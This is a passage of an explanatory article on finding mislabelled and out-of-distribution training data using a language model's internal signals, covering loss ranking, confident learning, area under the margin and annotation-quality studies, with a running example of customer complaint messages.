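# Finding mislabelled and out-of-distribution data with a language model's internal signals

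## Labelled data and the signals inside a language model

Label error detection is the search for examples in a dataset that have the wrong *label*. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" for an email or "positive" for a film review. Programs that sort text are trained and tested on labelled examples, so a wrong label can teach a program to make mistakes or make its correct output look like a mistake. Out-of-distribution detection is the related search for inputs unlike the data a model learned from, whatever their labels.

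Many methods for finding mislabelled and out-of-distribution data use a *language model*, a neural network that has learned to predict words from large amounts of text. These methods mostly use the model's *internal signals*, the numbers it computes while processing an example, rather than the text it writes.

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer messages, each labelled "complaint" or "not a complaint", and 500 of the labels are wrong. One of the mislabelled messages reads "Third time asking. Where is my refund?" An annotator in a hurry saw the question mark and chose "not a complaint". That label is an error under the company's labelling rules, whereas some messages are ambiguous enough that two careful readers could defend different labels.

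It is realistic for 5% of a dataset's labels to be wrong. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, report that checks of widely used text datasets had found around 2% of labels to be wrong, and sometimes more than 5%. When they added errors on purpose to test detection methods, they used a rate of 5%.

### Where labels enter

The first use of labelled data is in ordinary training. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe supervised learning as the most common way to build a classifier: an algorithm receives texts with their correct classes and learns to classify new texts. With a language model, this usually means *fine-tuning*. Developers take a model already trained on a huge amount of unlabelled text, add a small *classifier head* on top, and train on their own labelled examples. In BERT, an early and widely used language model,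 a head for two classes has 768 × 2 = 1,536 weights, compared with about 100 million in the model beneath it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the same textbook, note that such training typically freezes the language model or changes it only slightly.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the vectors from any chosen layer of a frozen model. Like the classifier head, it needs labelled examples and picks up their errors. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, use the word more loosely for any measurement on a trained model, but in work on language models it usually has the narrower sense.

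Training a chat model requires another kind of label. A person reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write replies like the chosen reply. The label is the person's choice, and it is wrong when the person marks the worse reply as better.

Labels are also needed after training. Builders keep some labelled examples out of training as a *test set* and compare the classifier's answers with the human ones. Textbooks call the human answers "gold labels". "Reference labels" is a more cautious name, meaning labels that an evaluator has decided to treat as correct. Whether the company fine-tuned on its 10,000 messages, trained a probe on them, or held some back as a test set, the data it used would contain some of the 500 errors.

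### Who supplies them

Experts are the traditional source of labels, and specialised work still relies on them. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives medical coding and legal triage as examples of fields that depend on classifiers trained on large expert-labelled datasets. Because experts are scarce and slow, people have found other ways to get labels, and George and colleagues describe three. In fraud detection and cyber security, specialists write rules that label the data automatically. For tasks that need no special knowledge, companies hire crowd workers over the internet, who also supply much of the human feedback used to train chat models. Some datasets are taken from the web with their labels, and nobody checks them.

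The newest source of labels is another language model. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a study of software vulnerability reports, describes the practice as increasingly common. Whether the labels are good enough depends on the task. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) cites work by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched or beat crowd workers on several classification tasks. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examined a subtler task, labelling how writers express evaluation, and found agreement too low to trust either human or machine labels for training a classifier, although the model did better than trainee linguists. It recommends checking label quality again for each new task.

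Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had crowd workers, students, an expert and a language model each label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Three crowd judgements on a sentence cost about £0.41. The language model, run on the researchers' own hardware, cost at most a quarter of a US cent per sentence, though a top commercial model would have cost about 36 cents. The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels. When annotators only had to name the topic and the sentiment, the source of the labels made little difference, and a fine-tuned Llama model scored between 84.9 and 86.4 out of 100 on all four sets. When they also had to mark the exact words that carried the topic, scores ranged from 65.5 with crowd labels to 71.5 with expert labels.

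In that study, the language model labelled every sentence five times and agreed with itself almost perfectly, yet classifiers trained on its labels did about as well as those trained on the students' labels. Consistent labels aren't necessarily correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Two of the students also misread the guidelines and marked a topic as "neutral" when the sentence never mentioned it. Their errors followed a pattern, unlike the random errors that researchers often add to a dataset when they want errors in known places (*injected noise*).

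Deciding whether a label is wrong requires knowing the rules the annotator was given, which are often unavailable. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers. For 90% of the tasks, the papers explained how the researchers recruited annotators. They released the guidelines for only 34% of the tasks and described any annotator training for 19%.

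### One message through a model

The refund message first becomes a list of nine *tokens*, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from the model's fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. BERT has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

Each layer does two things to a token's vector. An *attention* step brings in information from other tokens, so that "refund" can take on something of "third time asking". A *feed-forward* step then transforms the vector on its own. As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, both steps add their result to what was there before:

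new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector for a token at a given layer is called a *hidden state*, or activation. This short message has nine tokens and the model has twelve layers, so there are 108 hidden states, each a possible internal signal.

To classify the whole message, the model needs a single vector. BERT places a marker token in front of every text and uses that token's final hidden state. Other systems average the final hidden states of all the tokens or use the last token's. For each class, the classifier head multiplies the entries of this vector by that class's weights and adds up the products to get a score, called a *logit*.

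In a toy version with three numbers instead of 768, the hidden state is (1, −2, 0.5), the "complaint" weights are (0.8, −0.4, 0.8) and the "not a complaint" weights are (−0.4, 0.1, −0.8). The logit for "complaint" is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0, and the logit for "not a complaint" is −0.4 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −1.0.

Logits can be any size, so a function called *softmax* converts them into probabilities that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. For this message, "complaint" gets 0.953 and "not a complaint" gets 0.047. A model that writes text also applies softmax to logits at its last step, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, but its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. If such a model is asked whether the message is a complaint, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next token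 can serve as class probabilities.

So far the label has played no part. It comes in with the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small. The standard choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −log(probability of the given label)

The loss on the refund message is about 3.05 with its current, wrong label and would be about 0.05 with the correct one.

Training then asks how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The answer, one number per weight, is the *gradient*. For a weight in the classifier head, Jurafsky and Martin give it as

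gradient = (probability of the class − target) × input

where the input is the matching number in the hidden state and the target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other. With the correct label the bracket for "complaint" is 0.953 − 1 = −0.047. With the wrong label it is 0.953 − 0 = 0.953, about twenty times as large and opposite in sign. Training moves every weight a small distance against its gradient. In the toy model, with a step size of 0.1, one step on the mislabelled message cuts the probability of "complaint" from 0.95 to 0.88, and after four steps on this message alone the model predicts "not a complaint".

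Real training is less abrupt, because thousands of other messages also change the same weights. But a large network trained for long enough can still fit individual wrong labels, which is called *memorisation*. The loss on those examples is then low, so it can no longer be used to find them.

| Step | Internal signal | Depends on the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers process the tokens | Hidden states | No |
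| Classifier head scores the classes | Logits | No |
| Softmax | Probabilities | No |
| Comparison with the label | Loss | Yes |
| Training step | Gradient | Yes |

The last column matters because an unfamiliar input can show up in the first three signals without a label, but a label error is a mismatch between a text and its label. A method that starts from hidden states therefore has to bring in the label some other way, for instance by looking at the labels of messages with similar hidden states. The column describes a single pass through a finished model. If the model learned from the suspect labels, they may have affected even its hidden states.

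### Score, rank, review

In most methods, a *detector* uses one or more internal signals to give every example a suspicion score. People then review the examples from most to least suspicious until they reach a cut-off or run out of time. Examples above the cut-off are *flagged*. Klie and colleagues distinguish "scorers", which produce such a ranking, from "flaggers", which return only a yes or no for each example. Reviewers can turn a scorer into a flagger by choosing a cut-off, but they can't get a ranking from a flagger's yes-or-no output.

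A reviewer can correct a flagged example's label or remove the example. Many pipelines save money by skipping the reviewer and removing everything above the cut-off. George and colleagues point out that a rare example with a correct label can look just like a mislabelled one, and that a classifier trained without such examples gets worse on those cases. A milder option is to discard only the label and keep the text.

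Suppose the detector flags 1,000 messages, a tenth of the pile and as many as the company's reviewers have time to read, and 300 of them turn out to have wrong labels. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are truly wrong, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. *Recall* is the share of truly wrong examples that the detector flagged, here 300 out of 500, or 60%. Reading 1,000 messages at random would turn up about 50 errors, for a precision of 5% and a recall of 10%. Even a perfect detector would reach only 50% precision when flagging 1,000 messages, because only 500 have wrong labels. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that flagged nothing would still classify about 95% of the messages correctly.

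Precision and recall change with the cut-off. *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve, summarises the whole ranking in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. The company's data contain 500 × 9,500 = 4.75 million such pairs, and AUC is the share that the detector puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers report AUC, although Klie and colleagues discourage its use here because it overstates performance when errors are rare.

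A company with real data can calculate precision from the review, since the reviewers find out how many flagged labels were wrong. The review doesn't give recall, because nobody knows how many errors are among the 9,000 messages that no one read. Klie and colleagues suggest having experts label a subset very carefully and estimating recall from that.

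## Wrong labels, disputed labels and unfamiliar examples

Of the 1,000 messages the company's detector flagged, 700 had correct labels. Some of those probably got high suspicion scores by chance, but others were unusual for reasons other than a labelling mistake. People may disagree about the right label, or the message may be unlike the others or hard to classify. Reviewers who "correct" the labels on such messages add errors to the data.

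Telling these cases apart takes a labelling rule. Suppose the company's rule is that a message is a complaint if the customer expresses dissatisfaction with the company or its products. Five flagged messages might then come out like this:

| Message | Its label | Verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Third time asking. Where is my refund?" | not a complaint | Label error | Change the label |
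| "Well, that was quick." | complaint | Label variation | Record both readings, or sharpen the rule |
| "Wo finde ich meine Rechnung?" | not a complaint | Correct, but out of distribution | Keep it, and decide whether the classifier must handle German |
| "I'd have no complaints if the box had contained a kettle." | complaint | Correct, but hard | Keep it |
| "Ref 20417. The new kettle works perfectly, thanks." | not a complaint | Correct, with a spurious cue | Keep it, and strip out reference numbers |

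The refund message has a *label error*, because the customer is plainly dissatisfied. The customer who wrote "Well, that was quick" may mean it as praise or as sarcasm, so more than one label is defensible. Disagreement of this kind is called *label variation*. The German message, which asks where to find an invoice, is an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) example. A German complaint with the label "not a complaint" would be both out of distribution and mislabelled.

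The missing kettle is a hard example because the words "no complaints" suggest the wrong answer. Hard examples cause problems for detectors. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), mislabelled examples are likely to be hard to classify, but detection depends on the model giving clearly different probabilities to right and wrong labels.

A *spurious cue* is a feature that correlates with a label in one dataset but is irrelevant to the task. If the company's complaint form stamps a reference number on every message, a model can learn that a number means "complaint". A correctly labelled thank-you note sent through that form then looks mislabelled, and a wrong "complaint" label on a stamped message looks correct. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found such a cue in a benchmark for document classifiers, made up of 400,000 scanned pages from a tobacco litigation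 archive. Archive codes appear on 92% of the pages. A classifier given only features of the codes picked the labelled category, one of 16, 69% of the time.

### Borderline messages

"Parcel came a day late, no worries" is not a complaint under the company's rule, because the customer isn't dissatisfied. The message would be a complaint if the rule covered every report of a failure, and either label would be defensible if the rule were vague. Changing the rule can therefore turn a disputed label into a wrong one, even though the message and its label stay the same.

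The creators of the scanned-page collection never published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. They found scanned cheques under both "budget" and "invoice". Cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages they reviewed and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget" and counted every cheque labelled "invoice" as an error.

A job application sent to a complaints inbox has a correct label if the two classes are "complaint" and "not a complaint", but not if the classes are "complaint", "question" and "praise". Seven volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages, and Larson and Leach classed 5.17% as "unknown" because no category fitted them. Another 3.84% had the wrong label and clearly belonged in a different category, and 1.49% fitted their own category and at least one other. Larson and Leach add the three figures to get an error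 rate of 10.5%. Without the pages that fit several categories, which this report counts as label variation, the rate is 9.0%.

### How errors arise

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model of error from survey research. They split it into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + circumstances of the moment

Anyone would find "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" hard to label, because the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. An annotator without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. A tired annotator may get an easy question wrong one day and right the next.

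Researchers who study detection usually describe the resulting errors with a simpler set of *noise models*. Under uniform noise, every example has the same chance of a wrong label. Under class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true class, and a table called the *transition matrix* gives the probability that each true class receives each label. Under example-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the text. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) adds the annotator, r, and writes the general case as p(y | x, y*, r), where x is the text, y* is its true label and y is the label it received.

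Say that 2,000 of the company's 10,000 messages are really complaints. The same 500 errors could then fall in very different places:

| Noise model | Errors among 2,000 complaints | Errors among 8,000 other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 5% everywhere | 100 | 400 |
| Class-dependent, 20% and 1.25% | 400 | 100 |
| Example-dependent | 450, all on the 500 complaints phrased as questions | 50 |

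*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) treats random slips as uniform noise, which is probably easy to fix, and mistakes on examples that people find hard as example-dependent noise, which seems harder to fix. Other papers also connect these noise models to human behaviour.

### Why systematic errors are hardest to find

The refund message is a complaint phrased as a question, and in the last row of the table 90% of such messages have the wrong label. A model that had learned exactly how often the company gives each label to each kind of message would assign these complaints a probability of 0.9 for "not a complaint". Its loss would be −log(0.9), or 0.11, on the 450 wrong labels and −log(0.1), or 2.30, on the 50 correct ones. A reviewer working down a list ranked from highest loss to lowest would therefore see all 50 correct labels before any of the 450 errors. Under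 uniform noise, the same calculation gives a loss of 3.00 for wrong labels and 0.05 for correct ones, so ranking by loss would detect the errors almost perfectly.

Once more than half of the examples of some recognisable kind have the same wrong label, the ranking by loss reverses, and the mislabelled examples have lower loss than the correctly labelled ones. Below that point, clustered errors are harder to find than scattered ones, but they still have higher loss than correct labels. Larson and Leach argue that several standard detectors share this weakness because they judge each label with a model trained on the suspect labels.

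Their scanned pages include copies of a placeholder that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". It belongs to no category, but most copies are labelled "advertisement". The test set has 54 copies, 11 of them with other labels. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54. A check for disagreement between label and prediction would flag the 11 other labels but miss the 43 "advertisement" labels, which are also wrong.

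There is a similar gap between synthetic and real errors in text. *AlleNoise* (2024) is a text classification dataset in which 15% of the labels are real labelling mistakes. Well-established methods for training on noisy labels handled synthetic errors added to this dataset very well but failed on the real ones. The test covered training methods, not detectors, but a detector that does well on synthetic errors may also fail on real ones.

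Language models that annotate data make systematic errors too. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists typical ones, such as giving higher scores than people do or consistently misclassifying certain topics. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70B label a text dataset about relations between words and compared its mistakes with noise injected at a similar rate, around 50%. Uniform noise damaged every class about equally, whereas Llama's accuracy varied widely from class to class. Its mistakes followed the relationships between classes, and two other language models made similar mistakes.

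Asking a second model helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

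### Separating errors from disagreement

Loss can't separate an error from a minority reading, since the model gives both labels low probability. Testing detectors on this distinction requires knowing which unusual labels are mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) identifies such mistakes for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

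Four annotators, all trained in computational linguistics, labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations for 878 distinct labels. At least a month later, the same four people judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had proposed it now rejected their own explanation. Removing the 129 errors left 749 labels, an average of 1.5 per item, so plenty of disagreement remained.

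One text said that newspaper preprints (printed inserts) might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators compared it with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the text gives no upper limit, and everyone accepted that. One chose "entailment", but on review nobody agreed, including the annotator who chose it. Another chose "contradiction" and later changed their mind, though two other annotators found the explanation convincing. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count "contradiction" as an error because the annotator who chose it gave it up. If they had gone by the other annotators' votes, it would have been a valid label.

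Each detector then ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious and was scored by *average precision*, which summarises precision over the whole ranking. Random order scores 14.7, the percentage of labels that are errors. Datamaps, which ranks labels by the average probability a small model gives them during training, scored 22.8. GPT-4, which was also given the explanations, scored 31.3. Counting how many colleagues had approved a label's explanations scored 46.5. The best result, 50.4, came from counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label and using Datamaps to break ties.

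The detectors based on training history flagged disputed labels at least as often as wrong ones. Of the 100 labels each detector ranked most suspicious, 18 to 24 were errors, 18 to 30 were the only valid label on their item, and about half or more were valid labels on items with several valid labels.

Chew and colleagues later reanalysed the same annotations under two definitions of error. When they counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. Part of this link is built in, because they derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations. When they counted a label as an error if the annotator later rejected it, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators tended to stand by their reading of an ambiguous text even when others disagreed.

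### What happened when researchers removed the flagged labels

Two rounds of expert work on 500 items are expensive, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both. Four models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, wrote explanations for each possible label. Each model then scored its own explanations from 0 to 1, and a label counted as an error if the scores of all its explanations fell below a cut-off. Each model scored its explanations in three ways (alone, alongside its other explanations, and alongside those from all four models), which makes twelve variants.

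Three of the models produced explanations for all three labels on every item, while the human annotators had defended 1.76 labels per item on average. Only one of the twelve variants was better than Datamaps at detecting the errors that people had admitted to, with an average precision of 26.8, and the smaller models were close to random ordering.

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing flagged labels improves a classifier. They fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on the annotators' labels and compared their predictions with the choices of 100 crowd workers on each of 550 other items. They scored the predicted labels with F1, which combines precision and recall (higher is better). They used KL divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities were from the crowd's split of opinion (lower is better).

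| Labels used for fine-tuning | BERT F1 | BERT KL | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round human labels | 0.584 | 0.170 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Minus labels the annotators rejected | 0.550 | 0.251 | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Minus labels the language models rejected (range over twelve variants) | 0.586–0.642 | 0.170–0.246 | 0.629–0.676 | 0.159–0.279 |

Removing the errors that people had found made both classifiers worse on both measures. Removing what the language models flagged raised F1 in every variant, but KL got worse in 23 of 24 comparisons. These results don't show that the language models found errors better than the annotators did, because the classifiers were scored against a crowd's opinions, including its mistakes. A classifier can also lower its KL by hedging. When Zuo and colleagues trained BERT on targets that gave all three labels equal weight on every item,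 KL fell to 0.118, well below the result with human labels, while F1 dropped to 0.450.

### Errors built into the task

Some wrong labels from a language model would disappear with a better model, and others come from an unclear task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to measure the two parts on four educational text tasks with ordered labels, such as rating the grammar of language learners' sentences. An answer one step away from the reference label was a *boundary* error, and anything further away was a *conceptual* error. Two graduate students did a small sample of the same tasks with the same instructions. For each type of error, with h as the human error rate and m as the model's, the calculation is:

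task-driven error = m × h / (h + m)

model-specific error = m − task-driven error

GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Nearly all of the improvement was in model-specific errors, while task-driven errors changed by less than 1%. Better prompts, including prompts tuned on up to 300 labelled examples, also left task-driven errors mostly unchanged.

Part of that stability comes from the formula. If people are wrong 10% of the time and a model improves from 40% to 30%, the task-driven part moves only from 8.0% to 7.5%, whatever the reason for the improvement. This supposedly irreducible part also approaches zero as the model's error rate does. The formula doesn't account for whether people and models make mistakes on the same items. A survey gives better support for the distinction. The two students ranked the tasks by how blurred the categories felt, and their rankings matched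 the kinds of error they had made.

The distinction affects what the company should do about a wrong label. If its annotators and its language model both struggle with sarcasm, adding a paragraph on sarcasm to the annotation guidelines will help more than buying a better model.

### Whether a subjective task has true labels

All of this assumes that some labels are wrong, which is debatable for subjective tasks because people differ about what is hateful or offensive. If one annotator finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another doesn't, both have reported their judgement accurately. On this view, a detector that flags the less common label has found a minority opinion, and "correcting" the label erases that opinion from the data.

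Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, reply that whether this objection holds depends on what the dataset is for. It holds for *descriptive* annotation, which surveys people's beliefs. *Prescriptive* annotation asks people to apply one written standard. If a social media company is labelling data to enforce its content policy, a label that breaks the policy is wrong even if the annotator sincerely disagrees with the policy.

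In one study, 60 annotators in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group went by personal feeling, one followed detailed guidelines, and one had only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.20 for personal feeling, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition, so only the detailed guidelines improved agreement.

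Agreement doesn't make the guidelines right. Röttger and colleagues accept that someone has to choose which belief to write into them, possibly at the expense of minorities, and that they will always have gaps. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines, according to a leak in 2021, and still had to use personal judgement on some posts.

Descriptive annotation also contains errors, such as misclicks and misread sentences. Annotators can catch these errors when they review their own labels, which is why Weber-Genzel and colleagues relied on such reviews. A model's loss can't replace this review because it measures how unusual a label is, not whether the annotator meant it.

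## Loss, confidence and training history

The signals that need the least extra computation are the probability a model gives to an example's label and the resulting loss, because training computes both anyway. Suppose the company fine-tunes a language model on its 10,000 messages. After two passes through them, the model gives the refund message's wrong label, "not a complaint", a probability of 0.02, which makes the loss −log(0.02), or 3.9. A typical message with a correct label gets a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02, so the refund message appears near the top of a list sorted from highest to lowest loss.

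Sorting works because the model learns about refund messages mostly from other refund messages, most of which are labelled "complaint". Early in training, their combined effect on the weights is much larger than that of one wrong label.

Later in training, when the model gives correct labels a probability of 0.98, each correctly labelled message is 0.02 from its target. The refund message is 0.98 away, so it affects the weights as much as 49 of them. With enough further passes through the data, or *epochs*, the model memorises the wrong label, giving it a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02, the same as for a correct label.

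### After the model has memorised the errors

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this decline on images. They fine-tuned a model on small photographs with crowd workers' labels, about 40% of them wrong. After two epochs, ranking the photographs by loss gave an AUC of 0.98. After 40 epochs, when the model had fitted 99% of the wrong labels, the AUC was 0.76. The simplest check, counting the labels that differ from the model's prediction, stopped working with more training. In a sample with 39.4% wrong labels, the model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels after two epochs and 0.6% after 40.

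Results on text were worse. Li and colleagues tested nine combinations of language model and dataset, with 37% to 40% of the labels wrong. Scores computed from the finished model's outputs and other standard signals averaged an AUC between 0.53 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. A new score based on the direction of gradients detected the wrong labels better.

One remedy is to measure the loss before the model starts memorising. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained BERT to mark names of people, places and organisations in news text, after scrambling up to half of the labels. BERT learned the task in the first epochs, then improved very little for a while, and only later began to fit the scrambled labels. The same network without pre-training had no such plateau. Tänzer and colleagues measured every example's loss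 after four epochs and split the examples into a high-loss group and a low-loss group. The high-loss group contained 96% to 97% of the wrong labels, and 92% to 99% of the examples in it were mislabelled.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a similar sequence in language models trained on sums such as 3012 + 2473, some with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer to nearly 100% of the sums whose training answer was wrong. They memorised the wrong answers later.

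Both experiments used errors that the researchers had added. *NoiseBench* (2024), which also covers marking names in text, compared simulated errors with real ones from experts, crowd workers and automatic labelling. Models began to fit the real errors immediately and the simulated ones much later, so real errors left no clean early period for measuring the loss. This is probably because people's mistakes follow patterns, as with the complaints phrased as questions, and a model can learn a pattern without memorising individual examples.

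### Held-out loss and confident learning

Another way to avoid memorisation is to score each example with a model that never trained on it. This is easy for a test set. For training data, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, suggest dividing the data into parts, or *folds*, and scoring each fold with a model trained on the others. The resulting probabilities are called *out-of-sample*.

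*Confident learning* adds a rule for deciding which out-of-sample probabilities are suspicious. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set it out as follows:

1. Split the data into four folds and get out-of-sample probabilities for every example.
2. For each class, calculate a threshold, the average probability the models give that class on examples that have its label:

   threshold for class j = average of p(j | x) over all examples x labelled j

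3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the one with the highest probability. This is the example's likely label. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples in a table of given labels against likely labels, which Northcutt and colleagues call the *confident joint*.
5. Flag every example whose given label and likely label differ.

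The separate thresholds matter when a model is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the average is 0.95 for "not a complaint" and 0.60 for "complaint", which is rarer. If the refund message gets 0.70 for "complaint", the method flags its label because 0.70 is above that class's threshold. A message labelled "complaint" that gets 0.90 for "not a complaint" isn't flagged, because 0.90 is below the average for that class.

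The company's table might look like this:

| Given label | Likely "complaint" | Likely "not a complaint" | Left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 1,200 | 300 | 800 | 2,300 |
| Not a complaint | 60 | 5,940 | 1,700 | 7,700 |

The method flags 300 + 60 = 360 messages. To estimate the total number of errors, it scales each row up to its total. The first row gives 300 × 2,300 / 1,500 = 460 errors and the second gives 60 × 7,700 / 6,000 = 77, or 537 in total. Instead of removing the 360 flagged messages, the company could remove the 460 messages labelled "complaint" with the lowest probability for that label, and the 77 messages with the other label that have the lowest probability for it.

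Northcutt and colleagues proved that confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others under three conditions. The label noise must depend only on an example's true class. Each label must be more common on examples of its own class than on examples of any other class. Any errors in the model's probabilities must be too small to move them across a threshold.

The last condition is hard to meet. Li and colleagues satisfied the first two when they changed 40% of the labels in a 100-category image dataset to a similar category. Only 56% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong, and its AUC was 0.69. With the original labels, which they treated as all correct, it still flagged 4.6% of the images. Its AUC averaged 0.97 on their other image tests. Its four extra models took about 23 minutes to train on one graphics processor.

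### Does the extra machinery help?

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared confident learning with plain loss ranking on text. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each dataset's training data and sorted the held-out examples by loss. They also ranked the examples by the loss computed from the averaged probabilities of their three best models. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise a ranking much as average precision does.

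| Text dataset | Confident learning | Loss, one model | Loss, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Amazon product reviews | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Legal hearings | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Parts of speech in tweets, 5% injected errors | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Parts of speech in tweets, crowd labels | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), 5% injected errors | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

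Chong and colleagues estimate that reading the 5% of examples with the highest loss can find as many as two-thirds of the errors in a test set.

The table makes confident learning look worse than it is, because the method used probabilities from weaker models without pre-training. When Chong and colleagues applied it to the probabilities from their own three models, the scores on the last four datasets changed by at most 0.01. The gain came from the better language model, and confident learning's thresholds and table of counts then added almost nothing. Across 13 models, those with higher scores on a general test of language understanding were also better at finding errors.

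Five crowd workers judged each flagged film or product review, and a label counted as an error unless at least three of them agreed with it. Among the film reviews that confident learning flagged, 541 labels were errors by this rule, but for 358 of them no label had a majority. Many of those 358 are probably disputed labels, so a detector could score well on these reviews by finding label variation rather than errors.

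Chong and colleagues also tested how much the kind of error matters. In one version of the tweets, they replaced correct labels with wrong ones that a dissenting crowd worker had chosen. Many of these wrong labels had losses no higher than those of correct labels, whereas labels changed at random had clearly higher losses. Real errors in the film reviews resembled the crowd workers' mistakes. Held-out scoring prevents a model from memorising the label it scores, but the same habitual mistake can appear in every fold, so the model can still learn it from the folds it trains on.

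### Area under the margin

Detectors can also use the whole course of training. The *area under the margin*, from Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, starts with the difference between two logits:

margin = logit of the given label − largest logit of any other class

AUM = average of the margin over all epochs

In the toy model, the refund message had a logit of 2.0 for "complaint" and −1.0 for its given label, so its margin was −3.0. If its margins over four epochs are −3.0, −2.4, −0.6 and 2.0, the average is −1.0, even though the model has memorised the label by the last epoch. A message with a correct label would usually have a positive average.

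A suitable cut-off varies from dataset to dataset, so Pleiss and colleagues find one by deliberately mislabelling some examples. They invent an extra class and assign randomly chosen examples to it. With two real classes and 10,000 messages, a third of the messages would get the invented label. The model can learn that label only by memorising it, so the margins of these examples show how a wrong label behaves. The cut-off is the AUM that 99% of the planted examples fall below, and the method flags any other example at or below it. A second run with different planted examples covers the messages relabelled in the first. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the step size drops and memorisation speeds up, so together they take about as much compute as one ordinary training run.

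All the tests in the paper used images. When 40% of the labels in a ten-category dataset were changed at random, removing the flagged images cut the classifier's test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a classifier trained only on the correct labels. When 40% of each category's labels were instead changed to one neighbouring category, removing the flagged images only cut the error from 43.7% to 41.3%, compared with 10.8% for a classifier trained only on the correct labels.

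The difference comes from the planted examples. If 40% of bird photographs are labelled "dog", the model learns to give "dog" a probability of about 0.4 on any bird. It gives the invented class a probability of only about 1 in 11, because that is the class's share of the training data. The model therefore finds the planted labels much less probable than the real errors, and the cut-off they produce is too low to catch those errors.

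### Dataset cartography

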